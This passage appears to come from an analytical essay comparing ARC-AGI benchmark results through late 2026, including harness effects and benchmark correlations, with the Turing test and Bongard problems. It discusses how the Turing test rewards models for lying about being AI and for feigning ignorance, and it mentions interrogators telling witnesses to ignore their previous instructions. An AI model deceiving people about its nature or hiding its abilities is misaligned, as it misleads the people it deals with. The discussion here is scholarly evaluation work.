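| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
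| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapter |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapter |
| December 2026 | Best contest entries | – | 91.25% | 72.56% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testers had little time and ran ARC-AGI-3 only at "high" reasoning effort, while the 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 came from the "max" setting. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% cost $26,000 and its 99.9% cost $19,000. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves because it understood the games sooner. ARC Prize reports that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

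The foundation announced the results of its 2026 contests on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, according to Faisal. The previous year's winner scored 24%. The team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and nobody claimed that contest's $700,000 grand prize.

### What else was improving

The foundation's main evidence is that ARC scores jumped just when models began to reason at length before answering. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest models in March 2026 still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without such reasoning. The foundation attributes later coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, to the same advance.

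The timing fits, but the foundation's claim that ARC was the only benchmark at the time to show the change precisely is harder to accept, because OpenAI had announced o1, the model before o3, in September 2024 with large gains in competition mathematics.

The years when ARC scores barely rose are a bigger difficulty. GPT-4o could write working programs, explain a contract and converse in dozens of languages, and GPT-3 could do little of this reliably. Yet ARC scores rose only from 0% to 5% in the four years between them, which would suggest almost no progress. Chollet would reply that the larger models had memorised more skills without getting better at acquiring new ones. That position is consistent, but it makes ARC a measure of only one component of general ability. Most other tests would have been a better guide to how many kinds of work AI could do in 2023.

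ARC-AGI-1 has since had the opposite problem. In ARC Prize's table, ten entries between June and November 2026 share the same score, 98.5%. AI was still improving, since in November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A test can measure progress only while scores are between its floor and its ceiling. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 were in that range for about a year and a half, on ARC-AGI-2 for about a year, and on ARC-AGI-3, going by the adapter scores, for one summer.

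According to Faisal, the organisers say that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, needed the same abilities as the ARC-AGI-3 games: choosing goals, planning, remembering and exploring. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply between July and September 2026, and the Riemann proof followed in November. However, GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved a well-known conjecture by July, when it was doing badly on the games.

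AI models got better at nearly everything between 2024 and 2026, so scores would have risen on any test that was neither too easy nor too hard. The fact that ARC scores rose over the same period is therefore only weak evidence that they go with general ability. Comparing models available at about the same time, to see whether those that do well on ARC also do well elsewhere, would be more informative.

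### How closely scores on different tests move together

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ranked models on each of 17 benchmarks and calculated the rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks. This correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The median was 0.73 for all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore usually does well on benchmarks in other subjects too.

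Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single weighted sum of many tests captured about half of the variation in the scores, with every test counting positively toward the sum. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive across 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. The same pattern in people's test scores is the basis for *g*. In 2012, before anyone had measured this pattern in machines, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warned against assuming it existed. It now seems to hold, at least roughly, for general-purpose models.

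Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing models of different ages. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between tests with long histories and few results. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability across a primary school because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it is useless for predicting who reads better within a single class. Benchmark scores are surely more useful than that for comparing models released around the same time, but the published medians do not show how much more. The medians also cover many pairs of tests, so the figure for ARC could be well above or below them.

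Researchers also disagree on how many separate abilities the models have. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions one study that found three underlying factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four skills instead of one because a single scale can't correctly rank people and models together. Most people do almost perfectly on puzzles like ARC and little better than chance on hard science questions, while many models do the reverse. Epoch AI's own index does use a single scale, but Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 among the 59 tests behind it, so any agreement between the index and ARC is partly due to that overlap.

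In ARC Prize's results table, 19 entries from July to November 2026 have scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores works out at about 0.89, which is very high, although the foundation does not use the same harness for every entry. Yet the seven entries that scored between 61% and 82% on ARC-AGI-2 did much worse on ARC-AGI-3, where one scored 10% and the other six scored below 6%. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

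The models ranked in much the same order on both tests, so ARC-AGI-2 was a good guide to which model was better, but it was no guide to how high any of them would score on the other test. Someone who saw GPT-5.6 reach 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July might have concluded that it had nearly caught up with people at working out unfamiliar rules, and would have been badly surprised by how poorly it first played a simple game.

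These comparisons also cover a selected group of systems. ARC Prize normally tests commercial models only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, so that commercial pressure discourages overfitting. A company whose customers want help with programming and writing letters has little use for a model that can only solve puzzles, so the rule excludes the systems whose high scores would be the weakest evidence of general ability.

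### High scores from systems that can do little else

The contests are open to those other systems. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network that looks for the shortest program that turns a task's input grids into its output grids. It makes random changes to candidate programs and keeps the better ones, guided by built-in detectors for things like movement and sameness. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per task.

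That is a low score, but some general-purpose models do worse. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in October 2026. The foundation says the two sets of tasks are close in difficulty. Nemotron can discuss a photograph or summarise a report, which AlexNot cannot do, so a higher ARC score does not always mean greater general ability.

Small neural networks provide more cases. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the foundation's 2025 best paper prize, has about 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while large language models have hundreds of billions. ARC Prize credits it with about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times GPT-4o's score. CompressARC, another 2025 winner, trains a fresh network on each puzzle with no other data, yet scored between 20% and 34%. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that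 scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026.

Contest entries near the top are less clearly narrow. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. It runs offline on four graphics chips within 12 hours, so it is small compared with a commercial service. But it is built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available language model that has 176 billion parameters in the version Frieder used. Frieder removed parts of the model and stored the rest in about three bits per number to make it fit on the chips. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each task, and another step checks and corrects their answers.

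In that form the system does nothing except ARC, but most of its ability came from a general model trained on text and code, so it is poor evidence that a narrow program can score 90%. It does show that specialised engineering can raise a model's score well above what it would get alone, which matters when comparing such an entry with a commercial model tested without help. Fully narrow systems have so far reached only about 36% on ARC-AGI-2. As far as the published descriptions show, higher scores have needed a general model, which is a point in the test's favour.

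A higher score is decent evidence of greater general ability among general-purpose models that nobody prepared for the test. It is very weak evidence when a program built for the puzzles is compared with a general-purpose model, as with RF4 and o1 on Bongard problems.

### A model that could prove theorems but not play the games

In July 2026 OpenAI's results for its model GPT-5.6 Sol were puzzling. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for decades. The conjecture states that any network in which no single link is the only connection between two parts has a set of loops that together pass along every link exactly twice. The model had also finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, but it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games an ordinary person learns in a few minutes.

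OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low scores to two things the foundation's harness did to the model's memory.

1. It threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see which moves it had made, with any short notes it had attached, but not the plans or insights behind them. It had to work out the game again each time.
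2. When the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. Each frame of a game is a grid of 4,096 cells, so a long game could fill that space quickly, and the model then lost its earliest discoveries.

OpenAI changed both settings to the ones it uses in its own products. The model kept its reasoning from move to move, and when the record grew too long, the software replaced it with a summary, which is called compaction. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI also estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. A score of 100% means matching a fairly good human player on every level, so many people fall well short of it.

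These figures are for the public games, while the 7.8% is for the semi-private ones. The April report on ARC-AGI-3 described the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's policy page now describes them as harder, so it is unclear how to convert between the two scores. The comparison with people is safer because both played the same games. With its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about four fifths as high as the average person, much better than the official figure suggested.

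The foundation chose a bare harness because it wanted every model at launch to face the same conditions as a person who walks into a testing centre with no preparation, and because it had evidence that clever harnesses mislead. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tried them on the others. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when given one of these harnesses, but scored 0% on another game with or without it. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made, to show how little a public score can mean.

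Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. By September the foundation was publishing two scores and stating that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

High scores on abstract puzzles evidently do go with general ability. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% across the same settings. Thinking longer helps a model a great deal if it has to rebuild its understanding at each move, but a model that remembers does not need to. The standard score therefore partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself.

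Whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's model appears to be ahead on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on the table. Faisal gives standard scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra gets 100% and Gemini 4 Argon gets 97.5%. The foundation's summary table has one ARC-AGI-3 column, with 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2, and doesn't label the harness.

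A score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore reflects both the model and its harness, so a rise over time may come partly from a change of harness. The scores of 7.8% in July and 99.9% in September came from different harnesses as well as different models. With the standard harness in both months, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain for two months.

The harness can also make a model score below its ability. Most worries about benchmarks concern scores inflated by shortcuts or practice, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score was too low. Of the two official figures, the adapter score seems the better guide to general ability. People remember their earlier thinking as they play the games, and an intelligence test for people wouldn't erase that memory between moves. The standard score is useful for comparing companies on equal terms and for testing how a model performs without its usual support.

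Chollet's distinction between general and purpose-made settings is sensible but hard to apply in borderline cases. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares a general agent with one adapted to ARC-AGI-3. Both have a description of how levels, attempts and restarts work. The main difference is that the adapted agent's software sorts what it has seen by level and attempt and decides when to restart a game. The adapted agent can still do better than the general one. Its designers told it nothing about the rules of any game, but they knew what sort of test was coming, so its score includes a small amount of the human intelligence that the foundation wants to leave out.

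### Whether ARC's methods spread

In 2024 the foundation knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to ARC, and in 2026 more than 8,000 teams entered its contests. If puzzles supply methods that general intelligence needs, this effort should have produced them. Two techniques account for most of the progress on ARC.

The first is test-time training, in which a contest program changes its weights for every puzzle. An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, and it takes account of new examples only by reading them.

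1. Before the contest, the team trains a network on a large number of ARC-style tasks, many of them generated by software.
2. When the program meets a new task with, say, three pairs of grids, it makes variations by rotating and reflecting them and swapping colours. Eight orientations and ten recolourings turn three pairs into 240.
3. The program trains the network on these pairs for a short time.
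4. The network answers the test grid, and the program restores the original weights before the next task.

Rotated or recoloured copies of a puzzle are valid extra examples because a rule such as "keep the largest shape" still holds in them. A rule like "move everything down" changes direction when the grids are rotated, but it changes in the same way in every pair of the puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* calls test-time training the breakthrough of the 2024 contest, where it reached 53.5%. NVIDIA's winning entry in 2025 applied it to a model with 4 billion parameters.

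The second technique is program search, which the winner of the 2020 contest used. The winner's 142 grid operations give about 2.9 million three-step programs and 407 million four-step ones. Later teams had a language model propose the programs, so that the search concentrated on plausible ones. A computer runs each program on the example grids, and if the result is wrong, the model gets the error and tries again. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system like this, made by the company Poetiq, that also combines several independent runs. In SOAR, a 2025 prize winner, the language model is trained on records of its own searches, which brought openly available models up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

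ARC Prize (2025) groups such methods as "refinement loops", credits ARC with prompting several open-source versions, and expected them to push AI reasoning further in 2026. The idea is older, though. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode, which wrote entries for programming competitions, was already filtering a language model's programs by running them in 2022, and its FunSearch used automatic scoring to improve programs for mathematical problems in 2023. Coding agents write code, run it and fix what fails because programmers work that way, and they would have done so without ARC.

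The foundation expects the companies to adopt outside researchers' good ideas in their own models. Its one example is that researchers first used special prompts to get language models to write out their reasoning, and OpenAI later built this step into o1. This illustrates well how a method spreads, but that method did not come from ARC either.

The evidence that test-time training has spread is even weaker. Leading commercial models do not appear to retrain themselves on each customer's problem. Even Frieder does not use it on ARC-AGI-3, where the agent learns only by reading and by keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, all within Codex, OpenAI's general coding software.

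Much of the transfer has been from other tasks to abstract puzzles. The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from ChatGPT and Codex. Karten's *Continual Harness* took a system that had learned to play Pokémon games by saving memories and rewriting its own instructions, and tried it on ARC-AGI-3.

A few results do support the claim that work on these puzzles produces methods useful elsewhere. Case and Danger built the search procedure AlexNot for coloured grids, then adapted it to recover differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time, from small amounts of noisy data in physics, the life sciences and business. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first prize for papers in 2026. They give a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and let it search the record with code. Any agent that works for days could use this method, but it is too recent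 to know whether companies will adopt it.

Companies also reveal little about how they train their models. Several large laboratories told the foundation in 2024 that they had internal projects on ARC, and today's products may use some of what they learned without outsiders knowing. In the public record, researchers have tried out general methods on ARC far more often than work on ARC has produced them.

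## How Bongard-style tasks compare with the Turing test

ARC scores rank general-purpose models fairly well, but they come from one narrow family of problems. The best-known alternative is the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations and has to tell a machine from a person. A conversation can cover almost any topic, so a machine that converses convincingly would seem to need many abilities at once. Hofstadter thought the skill of solving Bongard problems was close to the core of intelligence, but he defended the Turing test with fewer reservations.

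### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because the answer depends on what people mean by the words. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version researchers usually use today, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

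Typing hides voices and faces, which Turing thought irrelevant. He believed that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In the sample exchange in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the respondent declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764, and finds a checkmate in chess. Its sum, 105621, is too low by 100. Turing may well have made the error on purpose, since a machine that always answered instantly and correctly would be easy to recognise.

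The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* traces the idea that open conversation needs general ability to Descartes, who argued in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. He called reason a universal instrument and thought a machine would need a special arrangement of parts for each task. Defenders of the test accept that open conversation needs general ability, but not that machines could never hold such a conversation.

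### Hofstadter's defence

Hofstadter (1981) defended the Turing test in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, a dialogue among three students, and in a later postscript called himself "an unabashed pusher of the validity of the Turing Test". Sandy, the student who speaks for the test, compares it to a particle accelerator. Physicists cannot look inside an atomic nucleus, so they fire particles at it and infer its structure from how the particles scatter. An interrogator studies a mind in the same way, using questions. Chris, another student, objects that this only supports guesses about what is inside. Sandy answers that people have no better evidence about one another's minds.

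Sandy also argues that an interrogator can't separate intellectual questions from other kinds. Explaining a novel or giving advice on a love affair takes an understanding of human motives. A chess program has no idea why it is playing or that it has an opponent. Likewise, a program built to solve Bongard problems need not know that anyone drew them. The Turing test is therefore far more demanding than Bongard problems, the other measure Hofstadter championed. He also claimed more for the Turing test. Sandy holds that anything that passes it would be a conscious, thinking being.

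In Hofstadter's dialogue, passing the Turing test is a sign of thought, but failing it does not rule thought out. Sandy grants that dogs and cats think and would fail, and adds that passing depends on who asks the questions and how deeply they may probe. Another character imagines one-minute, five-minute and hour-long versions. Hofstadter was defending a searching test by a demanding judge, and his argument gives much less support to a test based on a short chat with a stranger.

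In 1983, students at the University of Kansas invited Douglas Hofstadter to question Nicolai, which they described as a language program developed by the US Army. He tested it for about an hour, including with nonsense and words with two meanings, and attributed each clever reply to a programming trick. The replies actually came from three students typing in another room. In an earlier session, one of them had answered as himself, describing the night sky as "dark purple with stars", and almost nobody in the class suspected a person. In both sessions, the judges' conclusions depended heavily on what they already believed about computers.

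### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block published the most famous objection to the Turing test in the same year as Hofstadter's dialogue. If a team wrote down every possible one-hour conversation in which one side always replies sensibly, a very simple machine could pass a one-hour test by looking up its replies.

1. The judge types a remark.
2. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with that remark, picks one, and types its second line.
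3. The judge replies, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines.
4. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine that talks like an intelligent person by using conversations people have already written. All the intelligence would belong to those people. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, so behaviour alone cannot settle the question.

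Hofstadter's Sandy replies that the number of stored sentences would be "more than astronomical". A rough calculation supports this. In a recent 15-minute version of the test, a typical conversation had 22 messages, about 11 of them from the judge. If the judge had only 1,000 things to choose from at each turn, the machine would need $1{,}000^{11}$, or $10^{33}$, recorded conversations, far more than all the world's computers could store. Block answered that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. He was attacking the view that intelligence simply means behaving in certain ways, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. His argument is a much weaker reason to doubt a real machine that has passed a long test, because no real machine could have passed by looking up whole conversations.

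Block's objection is only a thought experiment for conversation, but it is a practical problem for any fixed, public set of puzzles. Foundalis's numbered list of answers to Bongard's hundred problems is a lookup table like Block's machine, with a hundred entries, and anyone could write it in an afternoon. ARC's organisers built something similar when they released software that replays winning moves on the public games.

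### Whether only a human could pass

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, attributed two claims to Turing: that a machine able to pass the test would be intelligent, and that people would be able to build one before long. French accepted the first but doubted the second, because a judge could ask what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people pick up without noticing. For example, a judge might ask how good a name "Flugly" would be for a glamorous film star. Nobody has studied the matter, but most English speakers would give it a low rating because it sounds like "ugly" and clumsy things. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argued that such questions can reveal even physical differences between the machine and a person.

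If French was right, a brilliant machine or alien would fail the Turing test because it had not grown up as a human. He therefore thought the test too centred on people to be a reasonable measure of general machine intelligence.

Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a computer needs no body to answer such questions. His program used statistics from a very large collection of text, reasoning that people's associations show up in what they write. Language models have since taken this idea much further, and some have passed versions of the test without having lived a human life. That counts against French's prediction, though he had a rigorous test in mind, and few judges in the experiments so far have questioned the contestants in the way he recommended.

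His complaint about fairness has held up better. Sociologists have used the same three-person game to test whether people can pass as members of another group. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, mention earlier work in which even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority. Failing an imitation game may therefore show only that someone has lived a different life, not that they are less intelligent.

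### The reward for deceiving the judge

The Turing test requires the machine, but not the person, to lie about what it is. Cameron Jones, a psychologist who has run the test on several language models, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that for the models it is "a game about lying". Chollet has complained that such a test encourages developers to teach their systems tricks instead of anything useful.

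Hofstadter's dialogue contains a partial reply. A man who regularly won Turing's original game would not have proved that he was a woman, but he would have shown insight into how women think and talk. Likewise, a machine that fools a careful judge must know a good deal about people. But the Turing test also rewards systems for hiding what they can do. For example, a model that knows the population of every country does better if it claims not to. On a Bongard problem or an ARC task, a solver never gains by pretending to be less capable than it is.

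### What happened when machines took the test

In Hofstadter's dialogue, the students imagine an annual contest with a prize for the most convincing program. The businessman Hugh Loebner later funded such a contest, which ran until 2019 without producing a machine that could pass a serious version of the Turing test. Language models changed this within a few years.

The main study is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), whose results first appeared in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, the website that also supplied the human comparison group for Bongard problems. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. The two groups played 1,023 games, with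 a median of eight messages per game.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts each. The plain prompt contained instructions to convince the interrogator that the model was human, along with some background such as recent news. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had picked the models and the persona after trying seven models and five prompts. They also tested GPT-4o with the plain prompt, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

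A third experiment, with 205 more people from Prolific, ran for 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. A score of 50% means interrogators could not tell the two apart, and a dash means the system did not take part.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
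|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa, plain | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28 | 42 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17 | 25 | – |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators more often than the real people did. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine may fit their idea of a person better than a real person who is terse or odd.

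Passing the Turing test usually means that interrogators did not do significantly better than chance, a result that a small experiment can produce too easily. Including ELIZA partly addresses this problem, because interrogators spotted it most of the time and so were not just guessing. Some individual results are still uncertain. LLaMa's 45% among students comes from 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 55%. GPT-4.5's results are too high for this uncertainty to matter.

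The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind that Turing had expected. Few interrogators said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though these tactics worked best. Interrogators who chose a witness as the human because it did not know something were among the most likely to be right.

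Segersven and Henttonen ran a Turing test in Finnish in May 2026. They expected the machine to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. The game had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Each of the 36 judges questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, which played a role it had written for itself. Seventeen judges correctly identified the machine, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

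Judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer in 23 of their interim assessments, and were right in two of those and wrong in 15. In contrast to the Nicolai case, they underestimated a machine because they thought they knew its limits. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game measures cultural competence within a particular social world and the judges' understanding of current AI, and is not a universal test of intelligence. There were so few judges that, leaving out the undecided ones, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from a third to about two thirds. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, which may have helped it.

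Machines are more convincing in some settings than in others. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier study with rock climbers, which found that a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared real group discussions with ones generated by GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and identified the human one 61% of the time. The length of the discussion made no significant difference overall.

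### What the results say about intelligence

Machines have therefore passed the Turing test by the usual definition. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, and they do not conclude that the models are as intelligent as people. In 1950 intelligence was the main thing a machine lacked, so intelligence and humanlikeness seemed to go together. Once computers could calculate, play chess and answer factual questions better than people, those abilities stopped being signs of a human, and interrogators turned to personality and style.

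The scores support that reading. GPT-4o could write software and summarise a contract, but with the plain prompt it did no better than a rule-following program from the 1960s. LLaMa-3.1 and GPT-5 were released about a year apart, yet their scores in the 15-minute test differed by only three or four points, which is well within chance. Adding a persona to GPT-4.5 raised its score from 36% to 73% without making the model any more capable. Changing the harness had a similarly large effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores. However, the better harness let a model use abilities it already had, such as remembering its plans, while the persona mostly consisted of instructions about which abilities to conceal.

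Jones and Bergen reject the idea that simple tricks fully explain the results, because every game compares the machine with a real person, and to score above 50% the machine has to seem more human than the person in most games. This is a fair point about conversation, but it doesn't help show whether one model is more generally able than another.

### Point by point

Bongard problems and ARC appear in separate columns because they differ in who marks the answer.

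| | Turing test | Bongard problems | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the solver does | Talks about anything the judge chooses | Finds and states the rule separating two sets of drawings | Applies an unstated rule to a grid, or learns a game |
| Who scores it | The judge who held the conversation | People, or another model, comparing the answer with the intended rule | Software |
| Right answer | None | One intended rule, though others may fit | One correct grid; in the games, winning in few moves |
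| Score | Share of judges who pick the machine | Problems solved | Percentage of tasks, or efficiency compared with people |
| Easiest way to cheat | A persona, slang, pretended ignorance | Published answers | Heavy practice on similar tasks |
| Human culture needed | A great deal | Some, such as arrows and letters | Very little |
| What it leaves out | Seeing, acting, long projects | Conversation, acting, most knowledge | Language, most knowledge |
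| What a pass shows | Those judges could not tell it from a person | It can find rules like these, if it had not seen the answers | It can work out unfamiliar rules of this kind |
| What a failure shows | Very little | Little, unless it fails on problems most people solve | It cannot yet learn something people can, if the harness is fair |

The choice of judge affects scores more in the Turing test than in Bongard-style tasks. LLaMa with its persona scored 20 points higher with Prolific workers than with students. Marking varies less on Bongard problems, where two people and an automatic judge gave GPT-4o almost the same total, although in different studies. Software marks ARC answers, so no one's opinion affects the score.

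What counts as doing well is the bigger difference when judging whether rising scores mean rising general ability. A more capable model normally scores higher on the puzzles, at least among general-purpose models that nobody prepared for them. In the Turing test, a more capable model may need instructions to act less capable, and a score above 50% has no clear meaning as a measure of ability, so the test works better as a threshold than as a measure of progress.

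Systems can also do well on one test and poorly on the other. Jones and Bergen found that judges in a simpler version of the Turing test, with one witness at a time, took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77% of the time. The same model solved 5% of ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and about a quarter of Bongard's hundred problems. The Tiny Recursive Model scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but can't produce a sentence, so it would fail a Turing test. Neither test can therefore be sufficient for general intelligence as people have it. The leading models of late 2026 score near the maximum on ARC and converse fluently, but they acquired both abilities through broad training, not by mastering one test and gaining the other ability as a result.

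Failing ARC is also more informative than failing the Turing test. A model can fail the Turing test simply by admitting to being an AI, whereas ordinary people can do ARC tasks and the solver has every reason to try. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the ARC games came partly from a harness that erased its reasoning.

A judge in a Turing test may ask anything, including one of Mitchell and Hofstadter's letter-string analogies, which fits on a single line, or a small ARC grid typed out as digits. Judges might well have exposed a model of GPT-4o's generation this way, since people solved such tasks easily and the model usually did not. But few of the interrogators in the 2025 experiments asked reasoning questions of any kind. The lack of such questions separates the test that machines have passed from the one Hofstadter defended. Adding puzzles would not be enough to close that gap now, because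 the best models would solve them, and a judge might have to look for answers that were too good for a person.

### Tests that mix the two

Goel (2015), in *Geometry, Drawings, Visual Thinking and Imagery*, proposed a visual Turing test with two parts. One part uses visual analogy problems like those in Raven's matrices, along with odd-one-out puzzles about geometry. Large numbers of people have taken these tests, so researchers can compare a machine's score with human scores. Goel wanted them to compare the mistakes as well. A machine that makes the same errors as people may be solving the problems in a similar way.

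In the other part, a judge shows the machine a simple drawing, such as a weight hanging from a pulley, and asks questions about it in ordinary language. Most people can name the main parts, say what the device is for, and predict what will happen when someone pulls the rope. Judges can make up any number of drawings, so the test is open-ended like a conversation. But the drawing makes bluffing harder, because a judge can tell when the machine gets the weight's direction wrong, whereas a machine that dodges a question about its childhood may seem shy.

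Goel's proposal fixes the worst feature of the Turing test, its lack of right answers, and brings back some of the language and everyday knowledge that Bongard problems and ARC leave out. A judge could question a solver about a Bongard problem in the same way, asking what the rule is, which part of a drawing matters, and how to change the drawing so that it belongs on the other side. Beger and colleagues already do part of this by asking models to use a rule in several ways. The drawback is that a competent person has to hold and judge each conversation. Goel's short workshop paper has no results, so it is unknown how well the combination would work in practice.

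Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, combined the two in another way, by asking "human or machine?" about tasks other than conversation. Three were in language, such as word association, and three were in vision, such as estimating colours and predicting where people will look. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems and ran 72,191 tests, using 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. These tasks test a much wider range of abilities than a chat does. But systems still score well by resembling people, so one that detected objects better than people do could lose marks for it, which could not happen with Goel's questions about pulleys.

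Websites have for years used a cruder combination of visual puzzle and Turing test, the CAPTCHA. A visitor has to read distorted text before logging in, and a computer acts as the judge. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that designers have to keep making these puzzles harder as programs learn to read them, and that nobody credits a program with general intelligence for solving one. The puzzles could separate people from machines only because the machines of the time were poor at reading distorted text.

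Many researchers conclude that no single test will be enough. Jones and Bergen treat the Turing test as one kind of evidence among others, valuable because real people conduct it and can follow up on anything suspicious. Goel draws the same conclusion from human testing, where psychologists use several tests because intelligence has several parts and changes with age. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes the classic test as covering only a small part of natural conversation and proposes a version in which several people and several AIs talk together.

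Hernández-Orallo and colleagues are the most specific about what to build instead. They want a broad, shared and regularly renewed collection of tests, with information about each item's difficulty and the abilities it requires. It could include Bongard problems, ARC tasks and conversation. Someone would still have to decide how much each should count, and a single total score would hide the fact that a system converses well but cannot recognize simple shapes.
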